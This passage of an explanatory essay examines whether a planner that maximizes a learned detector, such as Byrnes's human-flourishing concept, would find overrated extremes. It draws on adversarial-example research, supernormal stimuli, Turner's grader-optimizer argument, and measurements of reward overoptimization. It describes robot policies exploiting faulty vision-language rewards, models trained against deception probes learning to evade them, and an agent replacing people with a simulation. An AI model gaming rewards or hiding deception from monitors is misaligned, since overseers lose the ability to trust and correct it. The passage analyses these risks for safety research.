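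Part of that number comes from the procedure. Each search started from different random noise and stopped as soon as the network's confidence was high enough, so the results kept much of the noise's variety. But this could happen only because nearly every noise image was close to an image that the network confidently classified as a cat.

Training against adversarial examples helps somewhat. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers of small images in ten categories, and those more resistant to attacks accepted a narrower range of images. In the most resistant one, the search produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. Even so, the most resistant networks had about 250 effective directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs, and most categories still produced noise.

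### What good behavior on photographs guarantees

A detector can be accurate on every photograph its designers try and still respond most strongly to an arbitrary image. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit could tell photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. When the input was a photograph, it passed on the original score, for instance for feathers. When the input was synthetic, it passed on the score for something else. Gradient ascent on the "feather" detector then produced a donut or, in another version, the *Mona Lisa*. Doing this to every category at once lowered the classifier's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

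Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact circuit. But Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of the same separation in an unmodified classifier. In each layer, they compared the activity caused by real photographs of a category with the activity caused by a synthetic image made to maximize that category's score. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic image's activity resembled that of photographs from its own category about as little as the activity from photographs of unrelated categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The method used to make these synthetic images already favors natural-looking pictures, but its constraints did not make the network process them the way it processes photographs.

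Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's maximum and minimum guarantee almost nothing about its other values, unless one already knows a great deal about the function. They had in mind researchers who try to understand a neuron from its highest-scoring image. Byrnes's engineers would face the reverse problem, because they would know how the detector responds to labeled videos and need to predict its maximum. This inference can fail too, as it does for the feather detector.

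### Flaws or useful patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that really do predict the category, rather than from accidents of training that more data might remove. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label and robust if the correlation survives the worst small change an adversary can make to the input. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful pattern, robust or not, so it doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that also correlates with cats.

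In their main experiment, they took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories and altered each one slightly so that a trained network would assign it to a different category. All the dogs, for example, might become "cats". They labeled each image with its new category, so the whole set looked mislabeled to a human. Then they trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. When they chose the new categories at random instead of by a fixed rule, accuracy was 63.3%.

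The new network was trained on images of dogs labeled as cats, so anything it learned from the dogs' visible shape should have misled it. It must have learned to recognize real cats from the tiny alterations to the images. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes contain real information about the category, in a form that people don't use.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all of them do. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything that carries over to ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness for only one kind of training, and proposes counting a pattern as useful only if it helps across several kinds.

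To the extent that Ilyas and colleagues are right, collecting more photographs of the same sort won't help, because the faint texture appears with cats in those too. The two stop appearing together only when an optimizer adds the texture without the cat. This is a testable form of extremal Goodhart. A detector for human flourishing might likewise rely on things that accompany flourishing in every training video but that nobody values for their own sake.

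Recent explanations focus on the network's internal representations. Neural networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neural activity. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an optimizer can activate many features together so that it adds up. If a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, raising each of those by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1. This is the same arithmetic as for the weighted sum of pixels.

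Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. They think superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) is more cautious and concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

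The two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a network trained against attacks drops non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. In the paper's test on artificial data, where the researchers chose in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

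Later evidence contradicts a literal reading of Goodfellow's linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found more bends there than along lines in random directions. The networks are therefore not exactly linear between the two images, but thousands of small effects could still add up, because a function can bend many times and keep rising.

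Superposition matters most for Byrnes's plan, in which the detector would read the world model's own concepts rather than pixels. Superposition also occurs among a network's internal features, so a detector that reads them could still be vulnerable to the same kind of accumulation.

### Supernormal stimuli

Biologists studying animals found the first examples of extreme inputs that draw stronger responses than natural ones. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks from chicks than a realistic model of a gull's head. He also described oystercatchers that preferred to sit on an artificial egg far larger than any they could lay. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

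The rod has more of what triggers pecking than a real bill does, but it lacks everything else about a gull. The molecular smiley faces are similar, as are the fooling images that repeat one fragment of a category. Natural selection didn't eliminate the chicks' response to striped rods because gull nests don't contain them.

However, the chick's response is mostly inborn, and in Byrnes's scheme it would belong to the hardwired steering subsystem rather than the learned concepts. Learning seems to make such detectors more selective. In the 1960s, the biologist Jack Hailman found that chicks of a related species, the laughing gull, responded more selectively to realistic models after time in the nest. An AI with a rich concept of human flourishing would have had far more opportunity to learn than a newly hatched gull.

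### Driving neurons beyond natural images

Since 2019, neuroscientists have searched for the images that most excite particular neurons in living animals. They can't calculate gradients through a brain, so they have used two workarounds.

Carlos Ponce and colleagues evolved images to activate neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, an area that responds to complex objects. An artificial network turned lists of numbers into pictures, the monkeys looked at the pictures, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the lists whose pictures made a neuron fire most. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others combined shapes, colors and textures in ways that matched no obvious category.

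The other approach is to train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses and then run gradient ascent on that network. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this for V4, an intermediate visual area in macaques. When they showed the resulting images to the monkeys, the targeted neurons typically fired about 40% more than they had for natural images. Edgar Walker and colleagues used the same approach on thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, and their synthetic images also drove the neurons harder than the comparison images did. These images contained corners, checkerboards and other complex patterns that are common in natural scenes, instead of the simple striped patches that textbooks describe.

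The strongest stimulus for a biological neuron, as for an artificial one, is usually not a natural image. The brain's extremes look milder, though, because an increase of 40% is modest and the images often have recognizable content. Ponce and colleagues also found that the more a new image resembled a neuron's evolved image, the more strongly the neuron tended to respond, so these maxima are somewhat informative about ordinary behavior.

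But the searches were also much weaker. Ponce's image generator was trained on photographs and could hardly produce pure noise. The gradient searches could exploit only the quirks of a neuron that the artificial network had captured. These experiments therefore set a lower limit on how strongly an image can activate a neuron. A single neuron is also a poor stand-in for a concept. A monkey may not see an odd shape as a face, even if the shape makes one of its face-sensitive neurons fire strongly.

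### Changing what people see

Experiments on human judgment come closer to testing concepts. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo showed that small image changes derived from artificial networks can alter how people categorize images, although the changes that mislead networks had long seemed to have no effect on people. Changes derived from standard networks barely affected people's answers, but changes of the same overall size derived from networks trained to resist attacks strongly disrupted them and could push people toward a category the researchers had picked in advance. People could often see that something about the image had changed, but the experiments still revealed previously unknown small changes that could shift an image from one human category to another.

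Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported a subtler effect in the same year. They altered photographs slightly to raise a network's score for a category such as "cat" and asked people which of two altered images looked more like a cat. People chose the one the network scored higher only slightly more often than chance, but they did so even when the changes were very small, and without mistaking the pictures for cats.

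Human perception, then, looks stable partly because researchers lack good tools for attacking it. The effects grew when the artificial network became a better model of human vision, and an even better model might produce larger effects. Chong Guo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about neurons in 2022, when they developed a way to target neurons in the primate visual system with adversarial changes and found those neurons about as sensitive as artificial networks trained for robustness.

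People and networks still differ greatly. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) synthesized images and sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a late layer of a network as a natural image or sound did. People often couldn't recognize the synthetic versions, and neither could other networks, so each network seems to respond in the same way to a different set of inputs. The experiment didn't maximize any score, so an input can be meaningless to people even when it activates a detector only to an ordinary degree.

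### Whether brain-like learning would help

Brain-like learning might make a detector's worst errors rarer or less extreme. People don't see bedrooms in static, and no known search has found static that makes them do so. But the experiments give no reason to think the errors would disappear. Biological neurons respond most strongly to images that aren't natural, and small, well-chosen changes to an image can change how people categorize it.

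An artificial system would also lack one protection that brains have. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's concept of a cat, so attackers must use imperfect substitutes. In an AI built from artificial neurons, the gradient is available to any process with access to the network. Even if the AI's detector were exactly as good as a human's, a search could optimize against it far harder than anyone has been able to optimize against a human's.

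### From pixels to plans

How much of this applies to a planner depends on what its search can vary. In the image experiments, the optimizer sets 150,528 numbers independently, and every combination is a valid image. A planner has less freedom because the parts of a plan constrain one another. It can't raise the activity of a single concept in its world model by a hundredth without changing the others, because it has to think of a situation that would have this effect, and the world model has to treat that situation as possible. If its goal is real flourishing and not just the thought of it, the plan must also work. The planner may therefore be unable to use most of the directions that make gradient ascent so effective.

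Text is an intermediate case, since words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to accept exponentially many meaningless strings, as classifiers accept noise. But when Kwa and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring strings, they made only modest gains. Their search may have been too weak, or text may allow fewer misleading high-scoring inputs than pixels do.

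The kind of extreme a planner reaches also matters. The equivalent of noise might be a pointless arrangement of matter that would be hard to build. The futures that worry Byrnes and Yudkowsky are orderly and preserve part of the original concept while discarding the rest. The closest experimental parallels to those futures are Tinbergen's rod and the repetitive images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. Both came from searches over regular, structured objects, and a planner searches over such objects too. Restricting a search to things that could plausibly exist may therefore replace meaningless extremes with exaggerated ones.

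Plans are also harder to check than pictures. Anyone can see that static isn't a bedroom, but people might disagree about whether a strange future contained human flourishing, and some strange futures might deserve their high score. The image experiments show that a detector can be excellent on familiar inputs and still give its highest score to something that isn't an example of the concept. They don't show how often a detector of abstract concepts would make this mistake with a future that a planner could both think of and bring about.

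## Whether a planner would seek out situations that fool its own concept

In the image experiments, the optimizer only had to raise a score, so an image of static would do as well as an image of a bedroom. A planner that itself values human flourishing might behave differently. Parents who love their children don't look for whatever object would trigger the feeling of love most strongly. An AI that cared about flourishing might have equally little interest in things that merely activate its concept of flourishing.

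### Self-deception and honest mistakes

Byrnes's argument that his agent would not deceive itself partly supports this hope. An agent could raise its reading of human flourishing by editing its memories or feeding itself false video. But its world model would predict that people would be no better off, so the plan would score low.

The agent therefore looks for the plan with the highest value of

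present detector(the world that the agent expects after the plan)

and not for the plan with the highest value of

future detector(what the agent will believe after the plan)

Some invented numbers show how much this rules out.

| Plan | Present detector's score for the expected world | Reading after the plan | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve people's lives | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Delude itself | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
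| Replace people with a version of *The Sims* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that chose plans by comparing its detector's future readings would delude itself. Byrnes's agent judges plans with its present detector, so it rejects the delusion. It still builds the simulation, because its present detector overrates that future even though the agent predicts it accurately.

A participant in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* illustrates the difference with money. An agent that wants a million dollars could tamper with its own mind until it believes it has the money, or print a million counterfeit dollars. It rejects the tampering because it predicts that it still wouldn't have the money. But if training gave it a concept of money that includes counterfeits, it will print them and be satisfied, though the people who trained it will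 be disappointed.

A commenter on Byrnes's plan objected that people often settle for imitations of what they value. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, an oil that swells the arms without adding muscle. Some people who value harmony avoid every argument, which makes their conflicts harder to resolve. Someone who can't tell a happy smile from a pained one can, in practice, care only about the curve of the lips.

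Byrnes answered that these cases mix up several failures: engineers giving an AI the wrong value, an agent sacrificing its long-term wishes to its short-term ones, or an agent being wrong about the facts. A man who simply wants enormous arms makes no mistake by injecting synthol, apart from the danger to his health. Byrnes also thinks people can value things they will never perceive, so a person can care about the actual moon without seeing it.

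The commenter's point about correction is harder to answer. A person who mistakes a paper moon for the real one believes the moon is easy to protect. If they learned that it is a distant rock, the moon they cared about would be nearly out of reach. They would judge this change by their present values, which count the paper as the moon. The mechanism that keeps an agent from corrupting a good concept can therefore also keep it from repairing a bad one.

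People get some correction from outside their present values. In Byrnes's account, a child who eats too many sweets feels sick, the brainstem sends a negative reward, and the valence of sweets falls. He deliberately left this correction out of the plan for human flourishing. Engineers would set the valence once, and afterwards no reward signal would turn the agent against a hollow future it had learned to like.

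### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly in a series of 2022 essays that searching for inputs that fool an evaluation results from particular designs, and that an agent with values of its own has no reason to do it.

Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the boy value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

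At first, evaluation-child and value-child act alike. Evaluation-child picks whichever plan his mental model of his mother rates highest. As he gets smarter, he finds that the model rates plans slightly higher if they involve the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the man. So he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. Much later, he discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to do this, because he wants to work hard and writing the symbols isn't hard work.

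Evaluation-child aims for a high output from a fixed way of evaluating plans, and Turner calls any agent with such an aim a grader-optimizer. Evaluation-child doesn't tamper with his mother, who need not be alive. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader-optimizer, because they use the rating to choose a plan but don't plan in order to get a high rating.

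Turner doubts that a better grader would help. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He blames the design, in which one part of the system tries to fool another that is trying not to be fooled, rather than the complexity of human values. He therefore expects the same trouble whether the goal is making diamonds, petting dogs or planting flowers. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

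Turner also considers an agent that rates every possible plan by how strongly it activates the agent's own diamond concept, then picks the highest-rated plan. He expects that plan to activate the concept without producing many diamonds. He thinks the same would happen to a person who really loves candy if some process searched for the input that most excited the person's candy-related neurons. His argument implies that Byrnes's agent is not safe merely because the concept is its own, since an agent's own concept is no safer than a grader if the agent searches all possible plans for the one that activates it most.

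### Values that nobody maximizes

Turner instead describes a value as a shard, a bundle of small habits of thought acquired through past rewards. A person who values candy has thousands of these habits. One makes the person reach for candy when they see it, another makes "get candy" a goal when they are hungry and some is available, and another makes them salivate at the word "candy". Removing the salivation wouldn't stop the person from valuing candy, and the person's head may contain no single number that measures how much candy a plan contains. An imperfect shard therefore differs from an imperfect score, because nothing searches for the plan that the shard favors most.

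Turner's other argument is that a capable agent's values also guide what it chooses to think about. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could either study better ways to synthesize them or imagine in detail a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it to accept a useless plan. It can predict that imagining the superintelligence would yield few diamonds, so it studies synthesis and avoids the extreme error as it would any other waste of time.

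He sketches this agent in code, which he admits leaves a lot out. The program starts with an empty plan and gets five modifications from a generator. It adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until the generator produces no improvement. The program never ranks all possible plans, but each change it adopts raises its own estimate of how many diamonds the plan will lead to. Whether it reaches a strange extreme depends on which modifications the generator produces and whether the agent notices that something has gone wrong.

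Turner grants that his agents can make serious mistakes. A commenter imagined value-child reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, which would kill him. Turner agreed this could happen, but said the boy would not be looking for an error in his own judgment. He also accepts that shards can fool each other. For example, a desire for luxury might lead an agent to see buying a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that its desire to help people also favors the purchase.

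### What the critics answered

A critic of these essays replied that instilling exact values is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. The critic argued that an AI would manipulate an imperfect grader, and that an AI with imperfect values would compete with people for resources to pursue something inhuman. Turner answered that values need not be perfect, because an AI with a decent person's present values might do about as well as one with the values that person would reach after ideal reflection. This is plausible for small differences in values, but it leaves open how large a difference is safe.

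Another commenter thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, ignore whether a plan looks suspicious, and have to judge a vast range of options. A grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered patterns could lose a few of them and work as before, just as a candy shard can. This reply weakens the contrast between values and graders, but Byrnes's frozen detector has two of the features the commenter listed, since it never changes and a powerful planner would present it with a vast range of options.

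*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* contains a longer dispute over an agent that wants diamonds. The agent's concept of diamonds also covers "Liemonds", an invented substance that people don't value but the agent can make with far fewer resources. A critic of Turner's view predicts that the agent will fill the world with Liemonds. Many reinforcement learners are designed with one network that proposes actions, one that predicts the results and one that rates those results, and together they search for whatever gets the highest rating.

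The defender of Turner's view replies that the agent has no reason to consider making Liemonds. During training, it learned how to find diamonds, perhaps by studying geology or visiting jewelers. When it plans, it looks for ways to get diamonds, not ways to maximize the output of its value function. Making Liemonds takes different steps, which never earned it a reward, so its learned planning habits don't lead it to consider them.

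The critic replies that someone who values saving lives might conclude that freezing people's heads, so that computers can run their minds later, would save many lives. Natural selection shaped this person's values among people with bodies and genes, which uploaded minds lack. Yet the person reaches the idea by thinking about how to save lives, without looking for a flaw in the concept of a life.

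An agent could arrive at the *Sims* future without searching for loopholes, just by asking how to protect human flourishing from disease, war and unwanted change. Reflection would help if the agent's fuller understanding of flourishing disagreed with its quick judgment. But if the concept itself gives the simulation a high score, the agent can reflect at length and still approve, since it has no better standard to judge by. Turner's agent avoids being fooled, as judged by its own values, but Turner doesn't claim that those values must be the ones its designers intended.

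### When training changes the world model

So far, the detector and the world model have stayed fixed while the planner looked for an option they overrate. Training could also cause a false reading by changing the world model so that the concept of flourishing activates in thoughts about something else.

A similar danger arises in training language models. Engineers might use a probe, a small detector attached to a model's internal activity, to find deceptive thoughts, and penalize the model whenever the probe detects one. Because training adjusts the same weights that produce the thoughts, it can lower the penalty either by making the model more honest or by changing how the model represents deception until the probe misses it. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against such a detector selects partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this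 kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the warning for language models, unless interpretability becomes far more reliable. But Byrnes thinks brains do something similar without the most obvious failure. People feel good when they believe a distant friend is happy, even without seeing or hearing the friend. From this he infers that the brain's reward system can respond to particular activity inside the learned world model.

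Byrnes attributes the difference to the fact that brains store beliefs and desires in different places and update them differently. In his simple model, the valences are desires, and the world model supplies the thoughts they apply to. A system that inspects the world model's activity can influence the reward, which changes the valences, but the world model's parameters change only when it makes a wrong prediction. If the agent believes that its friend is miserable, the promise of reward doesn't directly change that belief. In the language model, by contrast, the penalty changes the parameters that produce its thoughts.

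He soon found an exception. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off a deception alarm. The reward wouldn't create the undetected plan, but if the agent happened to try it, the reward would make the agent more likely to try it again. The agent might also learn to avoid the alarm gradually, if plans that partly escape it earn a little more than plans that don't. Over many attempts, this amounts to a search for high-scoring plans, so separate updating doesn't fully protect an agent from its own planner.

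An agent can also influence a reading by directing its attention. Byrnes suggests that many autistic adults learned in childhood to direct their attention away from social cues, such as eye contact, that set off overwhelming reactions. They can still understand that another person is angry without having the automatic reaction. An AI might likewise have an accurate picture of the *Sims* future but develop a habit of thinking about its cheerful households rather than the people it replaced. In Byrnes's weighted sum over the parts of a thought, this would raise the valence without changing any belief.

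Some commenters questioned whether the brain is a good model. One proposed that people's sense of what others feel is hard to fool simply because they need it for so many other purposes. Byrnes replied that a belief's usefulness keeps it accurate but doesn't keep it connected to the reaction it should cause. Another commenter doubted that brains monitor anything as complicated as other people's mental states in this way, and found the idea more believable for spatial tasks such as moving an object.

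It is also uncertain whether engineers could copy the arrangement. A commenter suggested applying certain training updates only to the parameters responsible for desires, but noted that current networks may not have such parameters and that separating them might make a network less capable. Researchers have begun to use internal features of language models as rewards, but those models lack the separation that Byrnes's argument depends on.

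Even if the separation worked perfectly, a planner could still choose a future that an untouched detector overrates.

### Which agents would run into the problem

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model that evaluates or monitors it if the helper supplies the signal that the system optimizes, and less likely if the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. The risk also depends on the system's ability, including how much computing power it can spend on finding an exploit. Byrnes's detector gives the agent a strong incentive to exploit it, because the detector alone ranks the agent's plans. Whether the agent would find an exploit depends on how it searches.

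The breadth of the search matters because a planner can't choose an option that it never considers. Turner expects little trouble from this source if an agent chooses among a small set of actions, but a lot if each action can be a three-paragraph text. However, an AI that could only consider familiar plans would invent nothing, since even Nikola Tesla had no concept of a three-phase motor before he invented one. Engineers would presumably want a powerful planner for the plans that nobody has thought of.

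The source of the proposals matters as much as their number. The defender of Turner's view imagines an image generator that has learned to produce natural-looking pictures. He bets that if it drew 10,000 images, the five that a face detector scored highest would all show faces, even though gradient ascent on the same detector would produce nonsense. Picking the single best of 10,000 images applies about 8.2 nats of search pressure. The critic accepts that such a search is safe if finding a misleading image takes more pressure than that, but adds that nobody knows how much it takes and that an agent could repeat the selection many times.

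Suppose a generator proposes a badly overrated plan once in a billion tries. A planner that considers 10,000 plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing one. Now suppose the agent trains its generator on the highest-scoring plans. If partly overrated plans also score well, training on them could make badly overrated plans more common. If each round doubles their frequency, then after 20 rounds about one plan in a thousand is badly overrated, and a batch of 10,000 contains about ten. If partly overrated plans got no extra score, this increase might never start.

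The two debaters disagree about which of these is more realistic. The critic imagines an agent that stumbles on a trick every 100 training steps, while human labels take 50 steps to correct the rating. In the meantime, the agent earns rewards for trying tricks, and the correction changes the rating network without punishing that habit. The defender expects the habit to fade because the agent keeps earning rewards for its honest methods. But he assumes the agent keeps learning what counts as a diamond after its release, and an agent with a frozen detector wouldn't get those later corrections.

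Finally, reflection protects an agent only if the agent has some reason to reject the plan it rates highest. A person may reject a clever idea because it seems too extreme or conflicts with other things they care about. In the purest version of Byrnes's plan, only human flourishing has any valence, so nothing else could count against the *Sims* future unless the engineers had also built the agent to ask people first.

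## Experiments in which a learned score was maximized

Engineers already train robots, chatbots and image generators to maximize learned scores, and scientists use similar methods to search for new molecules and proteins. None of these systems plans toward a concept as broad as human flourishing, but researchers were able to compare the learned score with something closer to true value as an optimizer raised the score.

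Most of the experiments use a simpler form of reinforcement learning than Byrnes's agent does. The system has a policy, a learned rule for picking an action in each situation, and training makes actions more likely if they led to high scores, whether or not the scores were accurate.

### Robots that learn from pictures of success

It is hard to write a program that recognizes whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box. Engineers can instead collect pictures of the finished task, train a classifier to tell success from failure, and use its output as the reward:

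reward = log(probability of success, according to the classifier)

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain how training a robot to maximize a learned classifier's score goes wrong. As the robot explores, it reaches situations unlike any in the classifier's training data. The classifier wrongly accepts some of these as successes, and training then draws the robot toward them. To prevent this with a fixed classifier, engineers would need examples of failure from every kind of situation the robot could reach.

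*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier. After the robot acts for a while, the classifier learns to distinguish the user's pictures of success from the situations the robot has just reached. The policy then trains on the updated reward.

VICE treats every situation the robot reaches as a failure, including real successes. A simplified calculation shows why this can still work. Suppose a situation has probability density *p* among the user's examples and *r* among the robot's recent situations, and the classifier sees equally many of each. The most accurate classifier then gives it a success probability of

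*p* / (*p* + *r*)

A false success never appears among the user's examples, so *p* is zero and its score falls to zero, while a real success appears in both groups and keeps a positive score. VICE's classifier also accounts for how likely the policy was to choose each action.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier in simulation. They trained the fixed classifier on the same successes as VICE and on situations that a randomly acting robot reached. They measured true value by the final distance to the goal, which can be computed exactly in simulation.

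| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended up barely closer to its goal than the 3 meters at which it started. The last column shows results with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else. VICE did better than this accurate reward on two tasks, apparently because its learned score also gave partial credit for progress.

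Singh and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on three tasks, with 80 pictures of success for each. In some versions, a user also answered between 25 and 75 yes-or-no questions during training, each about the picture that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. Asking about the pictures the classifier was least sure of had worked less well, because training is damaged by false successes that the classifier rates highly. The table gives success rates over 10 attempts.

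| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | User's answers without VICE | VICE with user's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Exploitation may not explain every zero in the first column. In a simulated door-opening task, nearly every run failed both with a fixed classifier and with the true success signal. A robot can fail because its reward is wrong or because the reward gives too little guidance to learn from.

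Byrnes's frozen detector resembles the fixed classifier. Retraining the detector as VICE does would be harder for human flourishing than for mugs, because VICE penalizes whatever is missing from the user's examples. That would include good futures that nobody had thought of, as well as bad ones.

### Rewards from a written description

With a vision-language model, engineers don't need pictures of success. CLIP, the model that learned to match images with captions, turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. As *MARVL* (2026) explains, a common reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

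reward = (text embedding · image embedding) / (length of text embedding × length of image embedding)

Rocamonde and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward model to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits, sit in the lotus position and stand with raised arms. They described the goals in simple text, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and people judged whether the humanoid had succeeded. Results improved when the researchers added a second, neutral description and removed the parts of the embedding that didn't help to distinguish the goal description from the neutral one. Larger CLIP models gave better rewards, and the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest one publicly available at the time.

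Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP can give noise a much higher score than any photograph. The humanoid could not exploit this because it controlled only its joints, while the simulator rendered the images. Every image CLIP scored therefore showed a humanoid in a physically possible pose. This supports the idea that a planner has fewer ways to fool a detector than an optimizer that controls every pixel.

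Newer vision-language models still make mistakes on ordinary scenes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *MARVL* shows that rewards from vision-language models can fail to track a robot's progress even when it presses a button correctly.

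*VLAW* (2026) used a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to classify whether videos showed a robot succeeding, but it classified too many failures as successes. The researchers then counted a video as a success only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false successes in a test on 40 hand-labeled videos.

These mistakes occurred without any search for them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on such a reward in a simulated assembly task. A vision-language model often reported success before the robot had finished, and the policy learned to exploit these reports instead of learning the task.

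The failures in these robot experiments are more ordinary than edge instantiation. An unfinished task can look finished from the camera's position, so the policy can earn an undeserved reward without reaching a strange extreme. The CLIP results suggest that larger models may fix many such errors, but fixing them wouldn't show how those models score situations that no robot has yet been able to produce.

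### Reward models for chatbots

The best measurements of overoptimization come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then used an optimizer to search for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The gold model's score served as the true value, so the researchers could measure true value for any number of answers.

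Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the chatbot's ordinary answers. The gain in true value over those answers fitted two simple formulas:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. Roughly, *α* measures how much the optimizer gains at first, and *β* measures how strongly overoptimization counteracts that gain.

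In the earlier example with independent normal errors, *β* would be close to zero, because the winner's true value stays between 0.92 and 0.96 times *d* as the number of options grows from 10 to a million. A clearly positive *β* therefore suggests that the errors are not independent, light-tailed noise.

True value peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* − *β* log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1). The following table uses invented constants that give both methods nearly the same peak gain.

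| | Best-of-*n* (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.51, *β* = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| *d* at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.3 nats | 55 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

In this example, best-of-*n* should stop at about 1,400 options and would lose its whole gain by about 200 billion. Whatever the constants, best-of-*n* loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

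The real experiments also found that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence from the ordinary answers to achieve the same improvement, and that it overoptimizes more slowly as the divergence grows. But the relationship between the learned score and the gold score was similar for both methods. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different kinds of search, since 20 nats could be far too much for one and too little for another.

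Larger chatbots gained less from optimization, probably because their answers were already better beforehand. At least in this experiment, they did not overoptimize sooner than smaller ones. Their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned score and gold score was about as large.

These measurements date from 2022, and language models have changed a lot since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It measured how often GPT-4 rated the chatbot's answers above human-written ones. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

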